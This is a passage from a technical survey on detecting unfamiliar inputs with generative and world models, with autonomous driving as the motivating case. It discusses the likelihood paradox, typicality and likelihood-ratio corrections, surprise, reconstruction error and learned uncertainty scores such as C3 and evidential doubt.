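Diffusion models behave similarly. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the ELBO terms from the low-noise steps.

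Most of the bits in an image describe fine detail. Encoding a held-out CIFAR-10 photograph with Glow takes about 10,600 bits, while specifying which of the ten kinds of object it shows takes at most 3.3 bits. Even if a model were completely wrong about the object, slightly smoother texture in the image could make up for the lost likelihood.

Fog pulls pixel values towards a uniform grey, much as in the greying experiment. A model trained only in clear weather might therefore give a foggy scene a higher likelihood than its training scenes. The pale roof of an overturned lorry could also score high, because it is close to a single-colour image once it fills the view. A familiar avenue with sunlight through the leaves would score low because it is complex.

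A colour image of 120 by 80 pixels has 28,800 values. In the Gaussian model, halving the contrast of the whole image, as fog might, raises its log-likelihood by about 10,800 nats. If a strange object covers 20 by 20 pixels and each of its 1,200 values lowers the log-likelihood by 5 nats, the object lowers it by 6,000 nats. The foggy image containing the object therefore still has a higher log-likelihood than an ordinary clear one.

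The effect of night is harder to predict. Dark images are simple, which tends to raise their likelihood, but cameras add grain in poor light, which can lower it. Kim and Yoon added random noise to images of house numbers but not to the familiar photographs. With a noise standard deviation of about 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the AUROC for detecting the house numbers rose from near 0 to near 1. A night scene could therefore look very familiar or very unfamiliar, depending on the sensor. None of these experiments used driving images, so we can only infer how large these effects are on real roads.

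### Corrections and where they break

Since unfamiliar images can score too high as well as too low, an obvious repair is to flag both. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* does this for a batch of M images:

T = | average of −ln p(x) over the batch − average of −ln p(x) over the training images |

The training average estimates the model's entropy, so a large T means the batch is outside the typical set. The threshold is based on how large T usually gets for many batches of the same size drawn from held-out familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The false alarm rate was between 1% and 5% throughout.

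| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| VAE, clothing | digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Detection fails in the bottom row because PixelCNN assigns almost identical likelihoods to the clothing and the letters, and no batch size can separate two distributions that coincide. The same problem occurs with CIFAR-10 photographs when Glow is trained on faces.

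A car would also struggle to collect suitable batches. The test assumes independent images, but ten consecutive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so averaging them removes much less of the random variation. Differences within one image can also cancel. In the Gaussian model, if the upper half of an image has a variance of 0.25 and the lower half has a variance of 1.75, the variance averages 1 and the image's likelihood is typical. Fog above a cluttered roadworks site might produce such an image. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep separate likelihoods for many groups of variables, which could expose such cancellation. However, their test also works on batches, and they tried it only on tabular data and handwritten digits.

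Another repair subtracts whatever the background contributes. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the training images, which keep their general background statistics but lose much of their content. The score is

ratio = ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

and a low value marks an unfamiliar image. If both models have learned the background equally well, its contribution cancels. For a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.091 to 0.996. But someone has to choose how strongly to perturb the images, and for the CIFAR-10 experiment the developers tuned such settings on greyscale versions of the photographs, which served as known unfamiliar data.

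Serrà and colleagues avoid the second model by using a file compressor in its place:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high S means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image well compared with the trained model. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. The correction did much less for photographs that resemble the training data. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, it scored 0.535 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different kinds of object, and on another set of small photographs it lowered the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589.

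Kim and Yoon compared these corrections on one type of model, a residual flow. Like Glow, it computes likelihoods by transforming images into Gaussian noise. The table gives the AUROC for single images.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs / house numbers | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Photographs / faces | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
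| Faces / photographs | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| House numbers / photographs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Every score falls below 0.5 on at least one pair. A developer who knew what the unfamiliar images would look like could pick the right column, but would then have little need for a general detector.

### Likelihood regret for variational models

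Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the ratio and complexity scores work much less well on variational autoencoders (VAEs) than on Glow or PixelCNN. They attribute this partly to smaller gaps between likelihoods. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers differed by 1.40 bits per dimension under Glow but by only 0.49 under a VAE. The gap is probably smaller because the VAE's small latent state makes it ignore some detail.

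Their own score uses the two-part structure of the VAE. They keep the decoder fixed, start from the encoder's output q for the image, and adjust that output step by step until the ELBO for this one image stops improving:

regret(x) = highest ELBO(x) that any adjusted q reaches − ELBO(x) with the encoder's own q

The regret should be small for a familiar image, because the encoder should already be close to the best answer, but it may be large for an unfamiliar one. Using regret raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.161 to 0.876, and for detecting digits with a VAE trained on clothing from 0.165 to 0.999.

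The ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence between q and the exact distribution over latent states. The log-likelihood does not depend on q, so it cancels in the subtraction that defines regret. Regret therefore measures only the encoder's avoidable error, not how improbable the image is. In the earlier one-pixel example, an encoder that outputs the exact distribution has zero regret even for the extreme pixel value of 50.

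This makes regret a reasonable check on an embedding model, but it can miss inputs that the decoder cannot reconstruct. If the decoder cannot produce an image of an overturned lorry from any latent state, the latent state of an empty road may already be the best available, and the regret will be low. Regret also takes far more computation than a likelihood, because each frame requires its own series of optimisation steps through the decoder.

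### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures are not just a matter of choosing a better formula. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is out-of-distribution are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [ p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) ] × [ P(OOD) / P(ID) ]

where ID stands for in-distribution. A generative model estimates only p(x | ID). Without some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like, that number alone doesn't determine the odds.

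The density also depends on how the data are recorded, whereas the ratio does not. If a camera stores the logarithm of the brightness b instead of b itself, the density at b is multiplied by b. The log-density of a dark image with b = 0.01 everywhere then falls by 4.6 nats per value relative to that of a white image with b = 1, although the scenes have not changed. Over thousands of values, this could reverse which image has the higher density.

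Li, Lu and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that a model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Familiar data has a mean of 0, unfamiliar data has a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The model is a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an adjustable mean. It fits the familiar data best when its mean is 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the mean far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the model then assigns a lower likelihood to larger values.

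They found the same tension between fitting the data and detecting unfamiliar inputs in neural networks. They fitted Gaussians to an image classifier's features for ImageNet photographs, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one. As the fit worsened, detection of unfamiliar kinds of object steadily improved. Among flow models of different sizes trained on faces, those with the highest likelihoods were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on close-ups of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

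In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) score a new image by the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the image would change the network's weights. With this score, Glow models that they stopped early in training mostly detected unfamiliar images as well as fully trained models did, or better.

Typicality is open to the same criticism, because it depends on which feature one checks. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the all-zero point is highly atypical if one measures its distance from the centre, but it looks typical if one measures the average of its coordinates. Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that a detector should model only the differences that matter. They imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed might rate any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, which would not help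 it detect an aeroplane.

The criticism of uncertainty-based scores concerns classifiers. A network that has learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because its uncertainty is only about which of the two labels fits better. Across 14 image classifiers and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

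They argue that the same problem affects epistemic uncertainty. Unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about the weights, and therefore all epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer's uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting images of anything else.

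This argument is strongest where the data eventually determines every weight, as in a single layer on top of fixed features. It is weaker for a network with directions that the training inputs never constrain. Under Young's formula for the variance between ensemble members, those directions stay uncertain however many similar recordings are added. Five networks may therefore still disagree about cranes after a million more hours of recordings without one, although the collapse of uncertainty in large networks suggests that they could come to agree.

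For driving, whether a prediction is reliable also matters more than whether the input comes from another distribution, and disagreement between transition models at least concerns that prediction. Li, Lu and colleagues recommend deciding whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. For light fog, coping is usually better. They also doubt that training on examples of "anything else" can solve the problem, and they mention autonomous driving as a case where unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

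### Newer results that restore the ordering

Kim and Yoon's remedy follows from the entropy formula. If unfamiliar images score too high because they are too simple, adding noise to them should bring their scores below those of familiar images. Since nobody knows in advance which images are unfamiliar, Kim and Yoon add more noise to images that are less similar to the training images. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet, turns each image into a list of features, and λ is the highest cosine similarity between those features and the features of any training image. The method then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant, and computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

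The AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets, and no other likelihood-based score in the comparison did well on all ten. But λ alone did at least as well on nine of them. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the results hardly changed. The likelihood was measuring how much noise they had added, so most of the success comes from the similarity score.

They also tested whether the likelihood helps when similarity is a poor guide, by drawing artificial values of λ that separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76. The combined method reached 0.78 to 0.82. But the familiar images in this test were house numbers, for which the likelihood alone already scores above 0.99, so adding the noisy λ values lowered the score.

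Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, studied ordinary tables of measurements instead of images. Across 47 datasets, the likelihood from a simple flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset. They say the paradox occurs only when most competing detectors beat the likelihood by a clear margin, which never happened. This definition is strict, but a looser one would change little, since no competitor's AUROC was more than 0.17 higher on any dataset.

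They attribute the contrast with images to the smaller number of variables and the weaker correlations between them. In the Gaussian example, the likelihood gap grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random spread grows only with its square root. The gap is 29 standard deviations for 3,072 values and about 3 for 30 values, which is still large enough to mislead. When Kim and colleagues reduced images to 30 components, the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.08 to 0.35, which is still worse than guessing.

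Their test on image features is more useful for a world model. Using 512 learned features per image instead of raw pixels, the likelihood scored 0.95 on a benchmark made from CIFAR-10 but only 0.58 on one made from house numbers. This suggests fitting a density to latent states instead of images. That would avoid much of the problem with pixels, but it would still miss unfamiliar images that are mapped to familiar latent states.

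### What this means for the ELBO of a world model

A variational world model computes the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood of its observations, rather than the likelihood itself. A high ELBO therefore guarantees a high likelihood, but the likelihood may be high only because the scene is simple. A low ELBO can mean that the images are improbable under the world model, or that they are probable but the embedding model inferred poor latent states for them.

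The likelihood also depends on earlier frames, because the model's memory helps to predict each new one. When a car drives into a fog bank, the first foggy frames may fit the prediction badly. A minute later the memory represents a grey scene, and the next grey frame is easy to predict. The ELBO might therefore drop when conditions change and return to normal while the car is still in fog.

An image's simplicity affects the ELBO through the reconstruction term. With the fixed-variance decoder of the 2018 RSSM, this term is −½ times the squared error summed over all pixel values, plus a constant. Suppose fog halves the contrast of both the image and its reconstruction. The squared error falls to a quarter of its value. A drop from 400 to 100, for example, adds 150 nats to the ELBO, even though the reconstruction misses the same parts of the scene as before.

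The KL term is small compared with the reconstruction term. In a model with 32 discrete variables and DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture, the KL term is at most about 258 nats per frame. For a colour image of 120 by 80 pixels, a change of 0.02 in the average squared error per value shifts the reconstruction term by 288 nats. An alarm based on the total ELBO would therefore respond mostly to pixel errors, and a modest change in contrast could hide the largest possible disagreement between the embedding model and the transition model.

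## Scores from a single model: surprise, reconstruction error and learned error predictors

An alarm can use the two terms of a single trained model's ELBO as separate scores, so that pixel errors no longer mask the KL term. The KL term measures the gap between the embedding model's output and the transition model's, and researchers call it surprise when they use it as a score. The reconstruction term measures how badly the decoder redraws the camera image.

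### Surprise

Take one Gaussian latent variable for which the transition model predicted a mean of 0. The image then moves the inferred mean to 2, with a variance of 1. The surprise depends on how wide the prediction was:

| Predicted variance | Surprise if the mean stays at 0 | Surprise if it moves to 2 | Added by the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| 16 | 0.92 nats | 1.04 nats | 0.125 nats |

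With the wide prediction, most of the surprise comes from the image narrowing the forecast, which would happen even if nothing unusual occurred. The mean would have to move by almost 6 to produce 2 nats. Vague predictions therefore tend to keep surprise low, which is a practical problem for RSSMs, given the inflated noise that Becker and Neumann found. The predicted variance for a crane is also arbitrary, and if it is large, the crane's swing will cause little surprise.

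Chance causes the opposite error, high surprise when the forecast is correct. In the earlier van example, braking after a correct 10% forecast caused about 2.2 nats of surprise. A crane's swing would cause just as much if the model gave it a 10% chance only because it had never seen a crane. The two cases can't be told apart from a single event. Over many similar events, a correct 10% forecast produces about 0.29 nats on average, so an average that stays well above this would show that the forecast is wrong.

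Surprise also cannot be computed until the next image arrives. At ten images a second, that delay is only a tenth of a second, which is acceptable for a lorry lying 200 m ahead. But on black ice, surprise rises only after the car has braked and failed to slow. A planner cannot use surprise to choose between two manoeuvres, because the car has no images from either one yet.

### Reconstruction error

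Developers can compute this score in at least three ways:

- Redraw the image from the inferred latent state and compare the result with the camera image. This checks the embedding model and the decoder.
- Decode the latent state predicted before the image arrived, and compare that with the camera image. The score now includes errors of the transition model.
- Compare the two decoded images with each other. Blur that the decoder adds to both then cancels out.

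The comparison can also span more than one step. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a robot's world model predicts several future states, and the robot later compares them with what its sensors measured. The system raises an alarm if the average prediction error for the measurements or the reward passes a threshold. A longer horizon makes small errors easier to detect but delays the alarm.

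Like surprise, prediction error does not separate ignorance from chance. The decoded image is wrong both when the van brakes unexpectedly and when the crane swings. Even without prediction, wet leaves and gravel on a familiar road are hard to reconstruct.

An unfamiliar scene can still produce a low reconstruction error. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, warn that well-trained variational autoencoders can reconstruct things they never saw in training. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a different failure, in which the model reconstructs an unfamiliar scene as the nearest familiar one. For example, it may put the agent and the goal of an unknown maze in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The error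 is then large and correctly flags the maze as unfamiliar, but a planner that ignored it would steer around the wrong walls.

### Matching scores to driving anomalies

In a concept paper without experiments, Bogdoll and colleagues sorted driving anomalies by type and asked which detection methods a world model makes possible for each. In 2023, they knew of no method that used an action-conditioned world model to detect anomalies in sensor data.

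| Kind of anomaly | Example | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | snow, night, an unfamiliar region | reconstruction, model confidence, latent features |
| Object | an unknown object on the road | reconstruction |
| Scene | a known object in an unusual place | reconstruction |
| Scenario | a driver behaves abnormally | prediction |

The decoder gives an error for every pixel, so a poor reconstruction of the whole frame suggests a change of domain, while a poorly reconstructed patch suggests an unfamiliar object. A small object hardly changes confidence or latent features, because they describe the frame as a whole. Abnormal behaviour only becomes visible over time, so the transition model is the relevant part. Bogdoll and colleagues note that either its prediction errors or its epistemic uncertainty could be used to detect such behaviour.

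The overturned lorry is a scene anomaly in this scheme. Black ice doesn't clearly fit any category, since the image is ordinary and other drivers may be behaving normally, but prediction error would be the natural score for it. The car also can't choose the appropriate response from an alarm alone, because an unusual latent state could mean snow or a large unknown object close to the camera.

### A limit without a hand-set threshold

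Every score so far needs a threshold, and choosing one seems to require some idea of how large an unfamiliar event will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, instead compute a fresh limit for each image from the model itself. They use DreamerV2, an RSSM with discrete latent variables, and compare four distributions over the current latent state:

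- q(h, x), which uses the memory and the image
- p(h), which uses only the memory
- q(0, x), which uses only the image, with the memory blanked out
- p(0), which uses neither

Surprise is KL( q(h, x) ‖ p(h) ). The limit follows in four steps.

1. Measure how much the image helps on its own. The cross-entropy H(q, r) is the average of −ln r over draws from q, and it is small when r resembles q. The benefit of the image is B = H( q(h, x), p(0) ) − H( q(h, x), q(0, x) ).
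2. A cross-entropy equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of its left-hand distribution. That entropy is the same in both terms and cancels, which leaves B = KL( q(h, x) ‖ p(0) ) − KL( q(h, x) ‖ q(0, x) ).
3. Training pushes surprise towards zero on familiar data, while B stays positive as long as images are informative. In familiar conditions one would therefore expect KL( q(h, x) ‖ p(h) ) ≤ B.
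4. Sound the alarm whenever an image breaks this inequality. If B is negative, the alarm always sounds, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

The inequality is easier to interpret with both sides written as averages over q(h, x):

average of ln[ q(h, x) / p(h) ] ≤ average of ln[ q(0, x) / p(0) ]

The left side is what the image adds for a model with memory, and the right side is what it adds for a model without memory. A familiar image should add less when the model already has the previous frames.

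The invented cases below show what the limit changes. In each, the memory and the image together give the event a probability of 99%.

| Event | Memory only | Image only | Neither | Surprise | Limit B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van brakes, lights clearly visible | 10% | 90% | 5% | 2.22 | 2.84 | no |
| Crane swings, misleading image | 10% | 4% | 5% | 2.22 | −0.22 | yes |
| Van brakes where vans rarely do | 1% | 90% | 5% | 4.50 | 2.84 | yes |

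The van at the top and the crane cause equal surprise, but only the crane sets off the alarm, because its image is hard to interpret without context. The bottom row is a false alarm if vans do brake there once in a hundred times. The limit therefore allows for some ordinary randomness but still treats rare events as novel, even when the model forecast their probability correctly.

The inequality has little theoretical support. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive it for a perfectly fitted model with zero surprise, where it reduces to the condition that the image is informative on its own. Zero surprise would require the model to predict everything in every image, which is impossible in traffic. They call the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee, and note that it can fail even when nothing is novel, because KL divergences do not add up as distances do.

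For the tests, they trained agents on grid puzzles, Atari games and simulated robots seen through a camera, then permanently changed something in each environment. The comparison methods were the difference between the two decoded images and RIQN, an ensemble method designed to detect changed dynamics. Both had thresholds tuned for each environment. The table gives selected AUROCs and the average number of steps before the bound raised an alarm.

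| Change | Surprise | Decoded images | RIQN | Delay of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway game: cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.938 | 0.01 or less |
| Boxing game: one arm stops working | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 | 52.6 |
| Grid puzzle: lava appears near the goal | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.11 |
| Walking robot: much more friction | at least 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.722 | 5.9 |
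| Walking robot: slight image noise | 0.573 | 0.407 | 0.883 | 17.6 |
| Four-legged robot: heavily damped joints | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 | 112.9 |

Zollicoffer and colleagues computed the AUROC in the surprise column from the left side of the inequality, so it measures surprise alone. Only the delays and false alarms test the limit. In unchanged environments, the limit's false alarm rate was at most 1%, compared with an average of about 28% for RIQN on the robots and 31% on Atari. If that 1% applies to single images, a camera taking ten images a second could still cause up to six false alarms a minute.

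Surprise did no better than guessing at detecting the change in physics when the four-legged robot's joints were damped. At ten steps a second, a delay of 113 steps would be more than 11 seconds. Changes in friction were easier to detect for the walking robot, so these results don't establish how surprise would respond to a slippery road. All the changes were also permanent, which gives the detector many chances to catch them, whereas a crane might be in view for only a few seconds.

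In one experiment, an agent that always crossed a puzzle from left to right during training never saw the back of an open door. When the agent later started on the right, the bound flagged the door, and the bound's accuracy at identifying the real change, a disabled goal, was 0.49. Training from both sides raised this to 0.91. The door was normal, but the alarm correctly indicated missing training data. A driving model trained only on careful experts would also raise an alarm when the car first drifted across a lane marking, even on a familiar street.

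Zollicoffer and colleagues also adapted the method to IRIS, a transformer world model, and obtained AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.88 on the Freeway game. For a diffusion model, they had to compare images instead.

### Surprise that lasts

When a car is in trouble, its world model's surprise may stay high for several steps in a row, and an RSSM's memory could record this. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, August 2026) tested the idea on small DreamerV3 models. The paper defines confusion as surprise that persists over several steps, and novelty as an unfamiliar input, which the model may still predict well.

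The detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression that reads the 256 numbers in the memory and predicts whether the current surprise is above its median. Its output closely follows a running count of recent high-surprise steps:

Cₜ = Σᵢ γⁱ · [1 if surprise at step t − i was above the median, otherwise 0]

With γ = 0.95, a step's weight halves after about 13 more steps. On the cart-pole swing-up task, this count explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, compared with 52% for the current surprise alone.

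Aadithiyan then ran three tests on the same task. One measured how well each score picked out high-surprise moments among familiar states. For the matched confusion test, Aadithiyan pooled clean and noisy states, sorted them into ten bins by surprise and compared the states with the lowest and highest reconstruction errors within each bin. Surprise was nearly equal in the two groups, at 22.9 and 23.9 nats, but reconstruction error differed ninefold. The novelty test used states with Gaussian noise added to the observations. The table gives the AUROC.

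| Score | High surprise, familiar states | Matched confusion | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the memory | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.868 | 0.550 | 0.966 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.996 |

In the two right-hand columns, the ensemble detects new inputs but barely separates the matched groups, while the probe does the opposite. Aadithiyan's abstract puts the ensemble below chance on the confusion test, but the reported 0.550 is slightly above chance. Reconstruction error has no fair score on that test because it defines the groups.

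This definition also weakens the test, because high reconstruction error is only a proxy for a run of surprises. On a pendulum task, the two were slightly negatively correlated once surprise was held fixed, and the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.32 and 0.40. On a reaching task, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.67. The test therefore gives a clean result on only one task.

Aadithiyan compared the probe with a simpler score for deciding when an agent should check a real observation instead of continuing a rollout, with checks allowed on 30% of steps. The table shows the share of high-surprise events that each method caught.

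| Task | Probe | Surprise at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.626 | 0.632 |
| Reaching | 0.539 | 0.267 |
| Pendulum | 0.729 | 0.760 |

The probe clearly helped only on the reaching task. The models had about 12 million parameters and received three to six numbers per step instead of camera images. Noise added to such numbers is also an easy kind of novelty to detect. The running count may be more useful for a car, because a developer can compute it from past surprise without fitting a probe.

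### Predicting the error in advance

A developer can measure the world model's prediction error at every recorded moment, then train a network to estimate that error from the current state and the planned action alone. This gives a warning before the next image arrives.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, do this for a diffusion model that generates video of robot arms. Their method, C3, adds a small transformer that reads the video model's internal features, the action and the noise level. For each element of the compressed video, it outputs a confidence q, the probability that the generated value x̂ is close enough to the true value x*. The training label is

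y = 1 if |x̂ − x*| ≤ ε, otherwise 0

One version of the confidence network fixes the tolerance ε, another predicts which of several error ranges applies, and the most flexible version takes ε as an input. The loss can be the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the network's confidence and y is 1 if the error is within tolerance and 0 otherwise. If 70% of elements in similar situations are within tolerance, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.25. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true frequency. Losses with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules. The training signal for the confidence network does not flow back into the video model, so it does not affect what the video model learns.

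To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues sorted the confidences into 20 bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of elements that were accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of elements in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. On DROID, a large dataset of robot recordings, the expected error was 0.073 and the maximum error was 0.174.

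The out-of-distribution test used 50 trajectories recorded on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, with ten each for changes to the background, lighting, clutter, target object and gripper appearance. Calibration remained fairly good, with an expected calibration error of 0.100 and a maximum of 0.171. The confidence maps marked invented objects and false colours as doubtful.

A well-calibrated network may still be unable to locate errors. If 80% of elements are accurate, a network that outputs 0.8 everywhere has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell which elements are wrong. Mei and colleagues report no AUROC for distinguishing changed kitchens from familiar ones. On Bridge, their main dataset, confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.37 for the fixed tolerance and −0.17 for the flexible version). In a separate comparison, the variance among several videos from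 the same model had a correlation with error of 0.42, while C3, which required less computation, had one of −0.36. The signs differ because C3 measures confidence.

C3's confidence also doesn't separate ignorance from chance, because the label it learns from records only whether a prediction was wrong. C3 gave low confidence to areas hidden behind the robot's arm, which is sensible but doesn't indicate whether the scene is new. In traffic, it would probably give low confidence to every vehicle that might brake.

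*CondUQ* (2026) predicts errors over a longer horizon, estimating how far a world model will misjudge the angle of a T-shaped block over five prediction steps. It finds that error patterns differ clearly between groups of cases. *MEND* (2026) proposes a density-based score for latent world models that doesn't need labels.

Hansen and Wang also need no labels or extra training. One of their scores decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

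residual = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

If the predicted state corresponds to no scene the encoder can represent, decoding and re-encoding it will probably change it. The other two scores measure how much a prediction changes during the final denoising steps and how much it varies between random seeds. All three scores rose with the actual rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 simulated tasks. Fast motion raised them too, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by the typical change in the latent state per step. They describe the variation between seeds as epistemic, but with one set of weights it measures only the spread of outcomes the model predicts.

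### Learning how much evidence supports a prediction

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, published in September 2026, also produce a warning before the image arrives, but without training on errors. Their transition model outputs an amount of evidence eᵢ, which cannot be negative, for each of the K values of a discrete latent variable. With S for the total evidence and W for a constant, usually 2, the doubt and the prediction are

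u = W / (W + S)

p(value i) = (1 − u) · eᵢ/S + u/K

Doubt is 1 with no evidence, 0.2 when the evidence totals 8, and 0.01 when it totals 198. DreamerV3 always mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to assigning a total of 198 to both a van and a crane. Wen and colleagues let the uniform share vary, with a minimum of 1%.

The usual training objective cannot determine S, because many different totals produce the same prediction. They therefore add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero:

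penalty = β · Σ KL( Dir(e + W/K) ‖ Dir(W/K) )

Here β is a constant, the sum runs over the latent variables, and Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Evidence then remains only where it is needed to fit the recordings. If the model were a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, updated by Bayes' rule, S would equal the number of times that pair had occurred. A neural network shares its weights between all pairs, so S only tends to follow this count.

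Doubt is not purely epistemic either. According to Wen and colleagues' analysis, it settles no lower than the number of possible values times the probability of the rarest one. If a variable has three values that occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, doubt stays at 0.6 or above however much data the model has. With 32 values, at least one will usually be very rare, which makes the minimum low, but a familiar junction with many possible outcomes could still raise that minimum.

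The researchers added uncertainty estimates to four world models and trained them in a first-person maze with one room sealed off. They then opened the room, which had the same wall textures as the rest of the maze. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating frames of the new room from familiar frames. Every score in this test uses the frame being scored.

| World model | Doubt | Surprise | Reconstruction error | One-step prediction error |
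|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.52 | no decoder | 0.50 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Disagreement among three separately trained DreamerV3 models scored only 0.21. Reconstruction error detected Aadithiyan's noise almost perfectly, but by the same measure the new room appeared more familiar than nearly all of the maze. Plain, familiar walls are easier to reconstruct than noise, much as simple images receive high likelihoods. A closed lane marked with ordinary cones might likewise be easy to reconstruct.

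In a second experiment, they replaced the actions in rollouts with random ones and measured how much each score rose. For DreamerV3, doubt rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, while the entropy of the prediction rose by at most 14%. Doubt also crossed its alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls of a simulated running cheetah, typically four steps ahead, whereas the entropy gave no warning of any fall.

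An agent can act on these values. Wen and colleagues convert the doubt at each imagined step into a trust value and multiply the trust values along the rollout, so two steps with a doubt of 0.4 leave about 37% of the original trust. In one maze run, the agent turned back after three doubtful frames in a repainted dead end and reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. Across two altered mazes, the agent made 143 of 145 such turns inside a changed room.

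They compared doubt with the actual error of one-step predictions over one training run, but did not report a calibration error. Between 48,000 and 180,000 steps of experience, doubt fell from 0.194 to 0.093 and the error fell almost 25-fold, so the two fell together but not in proportion. Because the alarm thresholds were set using familiar frames, doubt is useful as a ranking even though its value is not a probability of being wrong.

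### Trusting the predictor on unfamiliar roads

An error predictor is a neural network trained on recorded moments, so its output for an unfamiliar scene is an extrapolation. Chua and colleagues found the same problem with predicted variances. If the overturned lorry produces the internal features of an empty road, the predictor will estimate the error normal for an empty road. Mei and colleagues accept that C3's theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. Their kitchen experiment suggests that the predictor can stay calibrated under moderate changes, but the robot, its task and the general setting stayed much the same.

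The doubt score has a better default, because its penalty lowers the evidence wherever the recordings do not support it. Training seems to matter a great deal for such a score. When Wen and colleagues applied their doubt formula to the unmodified DreamerV3, the AUROC for the new room was 0.24. A separate evidence network, fitted afterwards to each model's frozen features, scored between 0.30 and 0.85 in the maze and barely responded to random actions. The positive results come from mazes, simple games and simulated robots, none of which resembles a camera view of traffic.

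To train an error predictor on failures, a developer could leave one town or type of weather out of the world model's training data and use the errors the world model makes there. The predictor would need to learn from many such gaps, since fog may affect the internal features quite differently than a crane does. The developer could also train several predictors this way and measure how much they disagree, but this would help only if the features still distinguish the unfamiliar scene from a familiar one.

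## Why uncertainty can fall while a long prediction goes wrong

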